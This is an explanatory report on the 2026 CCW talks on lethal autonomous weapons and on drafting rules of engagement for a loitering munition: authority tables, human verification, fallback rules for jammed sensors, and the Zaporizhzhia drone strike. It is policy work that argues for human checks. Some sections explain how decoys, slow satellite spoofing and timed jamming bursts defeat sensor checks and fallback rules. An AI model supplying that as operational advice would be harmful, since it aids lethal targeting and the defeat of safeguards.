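The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons finished three years of work on a set of "elements" for a possible agreement on the night of 4 September 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The elements are not binding. Their text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the next day that the group had agreed on them, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

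The elements begin by describing the weapons they cover. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Hours before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that a system's capability determines whether the description applies, whatever its designers intended, according to a machine-made transcript published by the United Nations. On his reading, a Patriot battery would probably be covered even while its crew uses manual mode. Blanchard and Bruun, by contrast, sort systems partly by how a commander configures them.

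The chair also distinguished a group of targets that people have picked themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system chooses. In an order to attack "the six tanks at the bridge", people have picked the targets, whereas an order to attack "any of four types of armoured vehicle in this farmland" leaves the choice to the system, so a munition that carries out the second order still fits the description. The distinction is useful to a rule-writer whatever its legal future, because it separates approving a type of target from choosing a particular target.

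A week later, delegates discussed the result at a preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference. According to the chair's summary in the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and explain how people exercise them. They also include risk-reduction measures based on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances can be understood. The Italian delegate said that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". "Indirectly" seems to allow a commander to set the area and target type and leave the remaining steps to the munition.

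Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it did not regard "control and human judgment" as a new legal standard or as a demand for constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the text allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. Russia told the later meeting that human control is important but that states should decide its forms and methods themselves.

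### What negotiators removed on the last day

The Washington Post reported on 26 September that the United States and Russia had forced safeguards out of the draft rules for AI weapons, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to Fakti's summary of the story, the two delegations worked for about 15 hours in closed session and removed the requirement that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", a clause on ethical considerations, and a provision that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. The Insider's Russian-language summary, *США и Россия исключили из проекта правил для ИИ-оружия обязательную проверку цели*, adds that the changes came after the UN's cameras were off and civil society observers had left. The American and Russian foreign ministries and the UN did not answer the newspaper's questions.

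Earlier drafts and later statements support much of this account. The July draft, which the ICRC described in August, required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The chair's September summary contains neither word and refers instead to understanding a weapon's effects. Panama regretted the absence of ethical considerations and of some practical guidance on applying human judgment. France said the missing elements included limits on a system's ability to modify its mission parameters, legal reviews of modified systems and technical details of testing. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought important deletions and partly fundamental changes at the last minute.

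The evidence on human verification is weaker. Panama's remark fits the newspaper's account but does not mention checking targets. France said the report does contain "verification measures", although this may be an interpreter's translation of the French *contrôle*, which can mean checking or control. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, while Fakti reports that it applies only to "certain" targets. If Fakti is right, governments lost less than the headlines suggested.

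Austria also did not name the delegations responsible. The American delegate praised the paragraphs on human judgment as "critical advances" and said the group needed more time to decide when states should review modified systems. Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. These public positions are consistent with the Post's account, but only the Post's sources link the two governments to particular deletions.

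The deletions do not change existing law. Parties to Additional Protocol I must still do everything feasible to verify their targets, and Panama stressed that nobody can read the elements as incompatible with existing obligations. The July draft also prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in attack users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. That prohibition probably survived in some form, since Turkey still listed the paragraph containing it among the obligations a few hours before adoption. It is hard to see how a commander could anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. But the deletions removed wording that a staff could have copied into its own rules, and they left one fewer text to cite against an official who wants to field a weapon without measuring its reliability.

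### The review conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty arrived in Geneva after a committee of the UN General Assembly had approved a resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. According to Fakti's *UN begins debate on "killer robots"*, the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained. In December 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had opposed a resolution on the subject. Treaty supporters wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027.

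The convention decides by consensus, so majority support is not enough to adopt binding rules. The conference ran from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. A proposal by seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, to negotiate a formal treaty failed.

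Under the two-year compromise, an expert group will also recommend whether the new instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to A News. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the efforts had "run aground". On either view, a staff drafting rules of engagement cannot expect an international answer on human verification before 2028, so its own government has to supply one.

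### For and against checking every target

The best argument for mandatory verification is that a person can catch errors the software gives no sign of making, because people and classifiers tend to err for different reasons. A flaw in the software also repeats in every copy, so a hundred munitions can make the same mistake within minutes. Mandatory verification could also make responsibility easier to establish, because at least one person has looked at the object and approved the attack. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026) reports a warning that weaker rules could make it harder to establish who is responsible for a mistaken strike. A flexible word such as "appropriate" gives little protection, because a commander who is short of time can usually find a reason why less judgment is appropriate.

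Those who would let context decide whether a person must verify a target can point to cases where verification is impossible or useless. If ten missiles arrive within a minute and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, four go unchecked. A check also needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Russia argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, and this could be true where the software recognises targets better than a tired operator. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft even though there were people in the chain of decisions.

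In the bus example, much depends on the operator. The table's middle row assumes an operator who rejects nine out of ten buses that the munition flags and mistakenly rejects one in 20 armoured vehicles. The bottom row assumes one who trusts the software too much, rejecting only one flagged bus in five and approving every armoured vehicle. The munition's error rates come from testing, but the operators' are invented.

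| Who checks | Town: armour hit | Town: buses hit | Farmland: armour hit | Farmland: buses hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0 | 4.0 | 19.8 | 0.5 |
| A careful operator | 1.9 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.05 |
| An operator who trusts the software too much | 2.0 | 3.2 | 19.8 | 0.4 |

A careful check in the town prevents 3.6 mistaken attacks and lets about 0.1 armoured vehicles escape. In the farmland, it prevents only 0.45 mistaken attacks and lets about one armoured vehicle escape. This difference supports the argument from context. But the check is still worthwhile in the farmland if the commander thinks, as most presumably do, that hitting a bus is more than about 2.2 times as bad as letting an armoured vehicle escape (0.99 divided by 0.45).

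An operator who approves almost everything adds little as a check, but still satisfies a rule that requires only "human verification." Testers therefore need to measure how many planted errors a typical crew catches at a realistic pace. Whether crews keep that skill depends on their training.

On balance, human verification should be the default for attacks on ground targets, where a delay of seconds rarely leads to deaths. A higher commander could allow exceptions for named target types and stated periods, giving the reason in writing. Defence against incoming missiles is the clearest case for an exception. This keeps the flexibility that the United States and Russia want, but the commander has to decide on each exception openly and in advance.

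### When coalition partners have different rules

The data and settings that coalition partners share for autonomous weapons can reflect differences between their national rules of engagement. Suppose one country's drone labels a vehicle "hostile armour" and another country's munition attacks it. The first country may use that label once a vehicle is more likely than not to be enemy armour, which is Norway's legal standard for attack. The second may require 95% certainty before it attacks. In the farmland with five buses and 30 tractors, about 93% of the flagged objects are armoured vehicles, so the label would meet the first country's standard but not the second's.

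The remedy is to pass on the label with the image, time, sensor and error rates behind it. A headquarters can then also see when two allies' reports of a vehicle come from the same drone.

Partners may also disagree on the law. Turkey, a NATO member, reminded the Geneva meeting that it is not party to Additional Protocol I. The United States isn't either. Austria warned at the same meeting that many separate national approaches could undermine international law. The American delegate proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their legal duties, so partners could at least learn in advance where they differ.

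Coalitions often handle such differences by giving each country a "red card holder", an officer who can refuse to let their country's forces or equipment take part in an attack. This works well for a planned strike on a known building. With an autonomous munition, nobody knows which vehicle it will attack until it finds one, so the officer has to approve or refuse the target type, the area and the settings before launch. If the officer's government requires human verification, the officer can refuse to share the drone's data with any munition that attacks without that verification.

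For a joint mission, the simplest rule is to apply the strictest partner's requirement to each decision. But one government may forbid attacks near roads, another may insist on human verification, and a third may exclude the only target type in the area, so a large coalition could be unable to attack anything. Giving each country its own area avoids this, but only if each can find targets there without borrowed sensors. Whatever the partners choose, any partner that sees a mistake should have a direct line to the operator who can abort. Stopping an attack rarely needs a government's permission, and a call relayed through two national headquarters would probably arrive too late.

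### An authority table for the munition

An authority table sets out who may authorise an engagement for each target type and sensor condition. The table below covers Trumbull's munition when its sensors and video link are working. The farmland contains 20 armoured vehicles and five buses, but no tractors or friendly armour. The limits drafted earlier still apply, including two hours of operation and a pause after ten attacks. The ranks are illustrative, and jammed or failed sensors need their own rows.

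| Target and situation | Who approves the type and area | Who verifies the individual target | Who fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four listed types of armoured vehicle in the farmland, ordinary search | Brigade commander | Operator, from live video | Operator |
| The same types in the farmland, during an armoured attack | Brigade commander, for 30 minutes at a time | Munition, while the operator can stop it | Munition |
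| A truck believed to carry ammunition, in the farmland | Division commander, for that truck only | Operator, with a second current source | Operator, on the battery commander's order |
| Anything in the town | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| People on foot | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

In an ordinary search, the brigade commander approves the target types and the area. The munition cannot tell friendly armour from enemy armour of the same type, but brigade headquarters knows where friendly vehicles are. The operator verifies each vehicle because alerts come slowly enough to check. The operator also fires, since sending clear video to brigade would cause delay and add little information.

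During an armoured attack, two operators who need 20 seconds for each check can check only 12 vehicles in two minutes. If all 20 appear in that time, eight go unchecked and may reach friendly troops. The brigade commander may therefore let the munition verify targets, but the permission lapses after 30 minutes so that it cannot become normal practice. The munition then fires without waiting for approval, because waiting would bring back the delay. The operator watches and can stop an attack, although with several munitions in the air this is a weaker safeguard than approving each attack. When signing the permission, the commander should know that, at the tested error rates, there is about a 22% chance that the ten permitted attacks will include at least one on a bus.

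The truck is a target only because of how it is being used, so the division commander approves an attack on one particular truck. Division headquarters is more likely to know what the truck is carrying and whether the attack is worth the risk to people nearby. The operator guides the munition by video and confirms that this is the right truck, while the second source confirms that the ammunition is still on board. The battery commander gives the order so that someone other than the operator, who is concentrating on the video, checks that the approval is still valid. For this row, testers would need results for a typical operator using the camera, since the software's recognition rates are irrelevant.

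All three cells for the town read "Nobody" because the performance statement excludes towns, and two thirds of the munition's attacks there would hit buses. Putting a senior rank in those cells would suggest that seniority can make up for missing evidence. The three cells for people on foot are closed because the testers tried the munition only on vehicles, and because software cannot reliably tell whether a person is surrendering. Other weapons may still be available in both cases, under other rules.

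In every row, anyone in the launch unit or at brigade or division may order an abort. The same people may tighten a limit, but only the commander who approved a type or area may extend it.

### Repairing a vague rule

A first draft of the rule for an ordinary search might read:

> Operators will maintain appropriate human control over all engagements and will abort where necessary.

Two careful officers could read this differently. One might approve every attack, while the other launches ten munitions and watches for trouble. A repaired version would be:

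> For two hours after launch, the operator may attack a vehicle of the four listed types in the named farmland, but only after seeing the vehicle's tracks and turret on live video. If the operator is unsure or does not answer within 15 seconds, the munition does not attack. Anyone in the launch unit or at brigade or division who suspects a mistake may order an abort. Only the brigade commander may extend the time, enlarge the area or add a target type.

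The new wording replaces "appropriate human control" with a specific act, so it is possible to establish whether the operator performed it. It names visible features, so the operator cannot rely on a high confidence score instead of looking. If the operator does not respond, the munition now holds its attack, and engineers can build that rule into the software. The new wording also replaces "where necessary" with a suspicion of a mistake, so a junior soldier can speak up without proof.

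A tank under a camouflage net may show neither tracks nor turret, and under the repaired rule the operator will have to let it go. A commander who thinks this lets too many tanks go can ask the testers which other features distinguish a covered tank from a covered lorry, and add them to the rule if they are reliable enough.

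## Setting rules for jammed, deceived or failed sensors

The authority table for the loitering munition assumes working sensors and a clear video link, but an enemy with a jammer can take away either. A staff therefore needs fallback rules for unreliable inputs. Input is degraded when faults, weather, clutter or age have made it unreliable, and contested when an enemy is jamming it, falsifying it or using it to deceive. Mud on a camera lens and a laser shone into it may produce the same white picture, but an enemy using a laser will try something else once the crew adapts.

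### How a crew can tell that inputs are unreliable

The simplest sign of a faulty sensor is a failed self-test. *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, an American field manual, describes software that monitors the battery's own equipment for failures. A self-test can show that a receiver works, but not that the signal reaching it is genuine. It also helps only if the result reaches the people who decide whether to fire. The watch on USS Gettysburg did not know that its IFF was faulty.

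A lost link is usually obvious, though frozen video can look live for several seconds. If every message carries a time and a serial number, the receiver can detect stale and missing data. Silence alone is weak evidence of jamming, because a hill between the munition and its antenna has the same effect.

Sensors can also disagree. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) advises commanders to mix weapons and sensors so that one system makes up for the limits of another. A mix of sensors also lets the crew compare their readings. If the camera shows a river below but the satellite position puts the munition over a forest, at least one is wrong.

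Finally, a track may be implausible. An aircraft may seem to accelerate faster than any aircraft can, or appear in the middle of the radar's coverage without having crossed its edge. The number of objects flagged can also be implausible. In the farmland with 20 armoured vehicles and five buses, the munitions should flag about 20 objects. If they flag 60, the operator should stop trusting them before working out why the number is so high.

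All these checks raise false alarms, and testers need to measure how often. Suppose a monitor wrongly reports a fault once in every ten flight hours. Ten munitions that each fly for two hours will produce two false alarms per mission on average. If each alarm sends a munition home, the unit loses the use of about a fifth of its munitions on each mission, and someone will probably switch the monitor off within a week.

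### Why successful deception may trigger no warning

A good decoy disturbs neither the camera nor the link, and a heater inside it can make the thermal reading consistent with the camera image. Four decoys in the farmland would raise the number of flagged objects from about 20 to about 24. Nobody would find that odd, because the count of 20 was an intelligence estimate. The repaired rule for an ordinary search would not help much either, because it requires the operator to see tracks and a turret on live video, and a carefully built decoy will have both.

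False position data can also go undetected. Suppose the software rejects any satellite position that jumps more than 50 metres in a second. An enemy who shifts the apparent position by 2 metres a second never triggers that check, and after ten minutes the munition is 1,200 metres from where it should be. If the town is a kilometre from the edge of the farmland, the munition could be searching the town while its software shows it inside the permitted area. An inertial sensor, which estimates position from the munition's own movements, might reveal the shift. But cheap inertial sensors drift, so engineers often use the satellite signal to correct them, which would hide the deception. Comparing the ground below with stored images is a better check, provided the terrain has enough features.

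A fallback rule triggered by a warning therefore gives no protection against the best deceptions, so the rules for normal conditions have to provide it. The pause after ten attacks, for example, can help if somebody uses it to check what the munitions hit, because burnt-out wooden tanks are hard to mistake for real ones from close up.

### Stop, ask, narrow or carry on

When a warning does come, the munition or battery can stop, return the decision to a person, continue within narrower limits, or continue unchanged.

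Stopping is best for anyone the weapon might hit by mistake, and sensible when nobody knows what has gone wrong. For a munition in flight, the rule has to define "stop", because the munition must come down somewhere. It could fly to a named empty field and land with its warhead disarmed, though the enemy may then recover it intact and study its software. Stopping is riskiest in air defence, where it leaves the people below with only passive measures such as warnings, dispersal and shelters. An enemy who learns of the rule can also shield a whole column with just one jammer on the leading tank, for as long as the jammer has power.

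An operator who takes over a decision from the software may notice what it missed, especially with a second source of information. If the operator's only source is the camera that has failed, the referral mostly adds delay. Patriot has separate settings for identification (automatic or manual) and engagement (automatic or semi-automatic), so a commander who distrusts only the automatic identification can return that step to the crew. An enemy can also overload operators with referrals. If jamming makes ten munitions refer decisions at once, two operators who need 20 seconds for each check will take 100 seconds to answer them all. A vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 1.7 kilometres in that time. If nobody answers, a munition searching for ground targets should withhold its attack, as it does in an ordinary search.

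Narrower limits keep some of the weapon's usefulness. In the worse conditions described earlier, the munitions recognise 80% of armoured vehicles and mistake 20% of buses for them. In the farmland, they would attack 16 armoured vehicles and one bus on average, so 94% of attacks would hit armour, just short of the 95% that the rules require. If a stricter confidence setting cut those rates to 60% and 4%, the munitions would attack an average of 12 armoured vehicles and 0.2 buses. More than 98% of attacks would then hit armour, but four more armoured vehicles would escape. The rule is sound only if testers have measured the stricter setting in similar conditions, and few will have measured it under every kind of jamming. An enemy might also learn the limits and park just outside the smaller area, or build decoys good enough to pass the stricter setting.

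Continuing unchanged is right when the lost input no longer matters. If an operator has approved a tank as the target and the link fails two seconds before impact, breaking off could send the munition into something nobody has looked at. Ignoring harmless faults also gives the enemy less reason to jam. But the weapon may go on making errors at a rate nobody has measured, with nobody able to stop it. An enemy who can falsify the weapon's position will want it to continue, since a strike on a school bus may be worth more to them than a tank.

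The rule should therefore change with the phase of flight. The munition can stop while it is searching, refer the decision to a person when it has found something doubtful, and continue once it is diving at a target that a person has approved. The rule-writer has to define, in seconds or metres, the point at which the dive becomes final, and engineers have to confirm that the munition can still break off safely before that point.

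### Self-defence

These fallback rules should state that a crew keeps its right to defend itself. A crew told only to "stop if jammed" could be unsure whether it may fire at an incoming missile.

The right of self-defence does not improve the sensor data. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 fired in self-defence at an aircraft their system had wrongly labelled as a missile. A workable rule lets the crew fire at an immediate threat and specifies which evidence to use when the usual evidence has failed. For example, if the IFF equipment is faulty, the crew should disregard a missing reply and consider speed, height, direction and any sighting by eye.

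Self-defence should cover people and crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, but not a loitering munition, which has no crew to protect. If the munition's software treats jamming as an attack and dives at the source of the signal, it adds a target type that the staff has not approved. A staff that wants to attack jammers should add them to the list of approved targets, with test results to support the decision.

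### Orders for units that lose contact with headquarters

Air defenders worked on this problem long before machine learning. In American usage, "autonomous operation" describes a unit that has lost all communication with higher headquarters, rather than a kind of software. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for controlling its weapons and engaging hostile targets.

The unit can act because superiors have set its authority beforehand. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, the area air defence commander, who is responsible for air defence across a theatre, sets the conditions and limits under which lower control centres may use the commander's authority. These depend on the threat level and the complexity of the engagements. The U.S. Army (2020) likewise expects delegated authorities, acting under the joint commander's directives, to control its air-defence fire.

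Air Force doctrine names three tools that commanders can delegate further, down to the tactical level. These are weapons control status, air defence warnings (which indicate how likely an attack is) and fire control orders (which direct particular engagements). Two of the fire control orders, "cease fire" and "hold fire", both stop new launches. Under "cease fire", missiles in flight may continue, but under "hold fire" the crew must also destroy them if it can. An abort rule for a loitering munition could borrow this distinction, and it needs to be equally clear about munitions that are already diving.

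Under positive control of airspace, a controller tracks each aircraft and directs it by radio. Procedural control relies on corridors, heights and times agreed in advance, so it can continue when radios fail. An air-defense battery that has lost communications then has some reason to believe that an aircraft in the right corridor at the right time is friendly.

Under this model, a unit that loses contact keeps its authority but loses much of its picture of the sky. The Tornado's attackers were in roughly this position. The two criteria in the Air Force passage, threat and complexity, do not include the condition of the unit's own sensors. A staff that borrows the model should add this as a third criterion, so that a unit's authority shrinks when its picture degrades. An order for a cut-off unit should also include a time at which it lapses to a more cautious status, because "weapons free"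 may be sensible at noon and disastrous at four o'clock, when friendly aircraft are returning.

A munition out of contact needs tighter limits than a battery out of contact, because it has only the settings and checks that people loaded before launch. The battery's crew can still look outside, listen to a neighbour's radio or decide that an order no longer makes sense.

### A time budget for an incoming missile

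Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 300 metres a second. The ship's system needs 10 seconds to classify the missile, and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Detected at 25 km | Detected at 12 km, under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the missile arrives | 83 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Classification | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Interceptor's flight | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
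| Left for a person | 53 seconds | 10 seconds |

With 53 seconds, an operator can spend 20 seconds checking the track and 30 seconds asking headquarters, and still have 3 seconds to fire. Ten seconds is too short even for the check. The operator needs a detection distance of at least 15 kilometres to complete the check, and at least 24 kilometres to ask headquarters as well.

Ten seconds is optimistic because it assumes the interceptor meets the missile just as it reaches the ship. If the interception has to happen 3 kilometres away, the person loses those 10 seconds and has no time left. Jamming may also slow the classification, and the person would have to deal with any second missile in the same few seconds.

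If the watch officer spends those 10 seconds deciding whether jamming justifies a different rule, the missile will hit the ship. The commander therefore has to choose beforehand whether the system fires unless someone stops it or holds fire unless someone approves. The choice should depend mainly on what else is in the sky. Automatic fire is much less dangerous if no friendly aircraft can be in that sector, but it could repeat the errors of 2003 if aircraft are landing on a carrier nearby.

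Choosing early also gives the commander time to change the budget. A radar on another ship 13 kilometres closer to the threat could restore the missing 43 seconds, if its link to the first ship survives the jamming. The commander could also route returning aircraft away from the likely line of attack. Either measure can take hours to arrange.

Relying on one early human decision is an old idea. Hawley's 2017 paper for CNAS, an American think tank, describes how a person approved the start of engagements by Safeguard, Patriot's forerunner, and the computer then mostly fought the battle. He thought this reasonable for Safeguard, but one early approval could allow far more mistakes when friendly aircraft are present.

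### How jamming changed drones in Ukraine

Jamming tends to be strongest near the target, so a remotely piloted drone is most likely to lose its radio link there. Both sides in Ukraine have responded with software that can finish the attack alone. Russia's earlier AI-guided drones required a pilot to confirm the target and used AI only for the last few hundred metres, according to Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*, a Romanian account of New York Times reporting. With Ukraine's new interceptor drones, an operator similarly selects the incoming drone and gives the order, after which the interceptor can guide itself and attack, according to a Ukrainian defence ministry statement reported by Outlook India (2026).

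*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses such "last mile targeting" separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and argues that criticisms of one kind of system do not always apply to another. The distinction matters for fallback rules because, after the link fails, a drone that follows a tank its pilot chose is still carrying out a human decision, while one that searches for any tank is making a choice that nobody has checked.

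Both countries have also tested the second kind of drone. Russia spent months testing self-targeting on the V2U loitering munition and is understood to have begun AI-guided test flights of the cheaper, mass-produced Molniya in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

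Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that ten Ukrainian autonomous drones hit a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two combatants. He quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." A manufacturer has an interest in making its product sound effective, but rule-writers should worry about the kind of attack he describes.

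Jamming is a good explanation for why forces use last-mile guidance, but only a partial one for why they let drones find their own targets, since a pilot could often choose the target before the drone reaches the jammed area. Drones that find their own targets also reduce the need for pilots, which must appeal to forces that launch drones in waves.

### What investigators established about the Zaporizhzhia strike

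On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August The New York Times published an investigation that relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarise it. Some of the investigation's claims have much stronger evidence than others.

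| Statement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The explosion killed three people | Early Ukrainian reports gave two deaths, and later ones three | Established |
| Molniya drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | Reporters photographed the modules from two drones, and Nvidia identified them | Established for those two drones |
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator, and the attacking group sent no radio signals | Ukrainian investigators and air-defence officials | A Ukrainian finding |
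| The software could recognise and attack objects such as propane tanks | Ukrainian experts who read the unencrypted code | A Ukrainian finding |
| The drone that killed the three people chose its own final target | Inference from the hardware, code and radio silence | Plausible, not demonstrated |

Accounts differ on whether investigators recovered the fatal drone's own computer. Antena 3 and Tom's Hardware indicate that they did, while The Insider mentions computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting, according to Outlook India.

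Radio silence and missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot could intervene, but they do not show that a drone selected a target. A drone that matches the ground to stored images can fly in radio silence to a point its operators chose. The evidence for target selection is the code, so the Ukrainian experts' reading of it is the most important part of the case. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians, a description that depends on the last row of the table.

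Tom's Hardware reports that the drone never reached whatever it was aiming at. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. On this account, the immediate cause was a navigation failure, which a performance statement limited to recognition rates would not have covered. People had sent the drone towards the petrol station, so whether the station was a lawful target is a question about their decision.

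The missing antennas matter more to a rule-writer than the dispute over the code, because a drone with no receiver cannot return a decision to a person or respond to an abort command, whatever its operators learn after launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is jammed, only what people entered before launch matters to their liability. He is right about drones that search for a category of target, but if a pilot picked out one vehicle before the link failed, that choice can be examined too. He adds that after a jammed mission nobody can verify what the drone detected. The Ukrainians recovered quite a lot from the unencrypted modules, but the drones' owners could not do the same with wreckage in enemy territory.

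Zaporizhzhia's defenders have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A drone that no longer recognises the tanks might fly on, crash or attack the next best match, and only some of those outcomes would be safe for people nearby. A staff that fields such a weapon should have testers find out which of these it does, and write the rule so that the weapon must abort the attack if its search finds no match.

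### An authority table for abnormal conditions

The table below extends the munition's authority table to three abnormal conditions, with the same limits on area, time and number of attacks. "Contested" covers jamming or deception of the camera, position data or target data. If a jammer only cuts the link, the bottom row applies. Attacks in the town and on people on foot remain prohibited in every condition.

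| Condition | Armoured vehicles, ordinary search | Armoured vehicles, during an armoured attack | The named ammunition truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Operator verifies and fires | Munition verifies and fires, and the operator can stop it | Operator verifies with a second source and fires on the battery commander's order |
| Degraded | Operator fires after a second current source confirms the target | Operator verifies and fires | Nobody |
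| Contested | Nobody | Operator fires at a vehicle that friendly troops can see, on the battery commander's order | Nobody |
| Link lost | Munition finishes a dive the operator ordered, and otherwise stops | Munition attacks only inside a strip approved before launch, for ten minutes | Munition stops |

In an ordinary search, waiting does little harm, so the rules withdraw permissions quickly. An armoured attack puts friendly troops in danger, so some permission remains in each row. Under contested conditions, those troops can see nearby vehicles without relying on the munition's sensors, and can usually tell the operator which ones are their own. They cannot do this for vehicles out of their sight, which may be most of them.

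The strip in the bottom row is the riskiest permission in the table. The brigade commander should grant it only for ground that troops have recently confirmed to be free of civilian traffic and friendly armour, because a ceasefire order could not reach the munition. The munition should measure the ten minutes on its own clock, because an enemy who can falsify satellite navigation can also falsify the time it supplies. The truck has no such exception because testers tried the software only on armoured vehicles, so nobody knows whether it could keep tracking the right truck without the operator.

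If two abnormal conditions apply at once, an attack must satisfy the rules in both rows. A munition that has lost its link and has conflicting position data must therefore stop its attack, because the contested row requires an operator it cannot reach. It should disarm its warhead before looking for the empty field, in case it cannot find the field.

Anyone in the launch unit, at brigade or at division may declare a worse condition on suspicion alone, and the change takes effect immediately. If they don't know the cause of a fault, they should declare "contested", because an enemy may have caused it. The munition automatically declares the link lost after ten seconds without a valid message, and the crew's console uses the same limit. If the timers differed, an operator could believe that a munition was still waiting for approval after it had begun to act alone.

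The person who declares the change must tell every operator of the same type of munition, the battery commander, brigade headquarters, friendly troops in the area and any partner who uses the munition's data. The message should give the time and place, the sign that caused concern and the new condition. Operators of the same type of munition need it first because theirs may have the same fault without having shown it yet.

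Returning to normal needs more than a quiet screen, and only the brigade commander, who approved the area, may order it. The proof depends on the condition:

- After degraded input, the crew has found the cause and removed it, or the weather has cleared, and the munition correctly identifies a vehicle whose type the crew already knows.
- After contested input, a source outside the munition shows that the jamming has ended or explains the false targets, and the munition's position has matched known landmarks for 15 minutes.
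- After a lost link, the operator has seen current video and confirmed the munition's position and remaining time. Approvals given before the break have lapsed, apart from a dive already under way.

An enemy can exploit the 15-minute wait too. Eight ten-second bursts of interference, spread over two hours, could keep the munition out of an ordinary search for the whole mission, and bursts that short are hard to trace. If the commander shortens the wait, the enemy can lure the munition back by pausing the jamming. It is usually better to keep the wait and attack the jammer with another weapon, such as artillery aimed at surveyed coordinates, which does not depend on the munition's camera or position data.

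## Putting the rules into software and rehearsing them with crews

A rule such as "the munition stops ten seconds after it loses its link" has no effect until an engineer turns it into code. A rule that gives an operator 15 seconds to judge a target does little good if the operator has never practised judging one that fast. Some rules can be coded with almost no loss of meaning, but others depend on terms such as "threaten" or "excessive", which no sensor can measure, so people have to keep applying them.

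### Which rules a machine can test

| Rule | What software can test | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only in the named area | Whether the target's coordinates lie inside a boundary | Where the boundary should run |
| Attack only until 18:00 | The time on a clock | Whether the reason for the permission still holds |
| Attack only four listed types of vehicle | Whether the classifier's label is on the list and its score is high enough | Whether each type belongs on the list |
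| Pause after ten attacks | A count | Whether the results justify more attacks |
| Fire on anyone who shows hostile intent | Speed, distance and direction | What the person means to do |
| Hold fire if civilian harm would be excessive | How many people the sensor detects near the target | How much harm this target could justify |

Areas, times, target lists and counts are easy to encode because the software only has to compare a measurement with a value someone has already chosen. "Hostile intent", the ROE term for signs that someone is about to attack, is much harder to encode. Software can measure that a car is approaching a checkpoint at 90 kilometres an hour, but it can't determine from the speed whether the driver is carrying a bomb or taking a sick child to hospital.

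"Excessive" harm is also hard to encode, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) surveyed attempts to build ethical rules into machines and concluded that no known program for vetting a machine's actions could work out whether a response is proportionate.

When a rule is hard to test, staff can sometimes replace it with a stricter one that is easy to test, such as "Break off if the camera detects anyone within 100 metres of the target".

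### One sentence turned into five conditions

Suppose the ROE contain this sentence: "Until 18:00, the unit may attack enemy armoured vehicles in the named farmland that threaten friendly troops." An engineer might translate it for the loitering munition as follows. The figures are invented.

| Words in the rule | Condition in the software | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Until 18:00 | The munition will strike before 18:00 by its own clock | Almost nothing |
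| In the named farmland | The target's estimated position is at least 100 metres inside the boundary | Tanks near the edge escape |
| Armoured vehicles | The label is one of four types, with a score above the tested setting | Other types escape, and a mislabelled bus passes |
| Enemy | Position reports less than 30 seconds old show no friendly vehicle within 500 metres | A friendly tank with a broken tracker passes |
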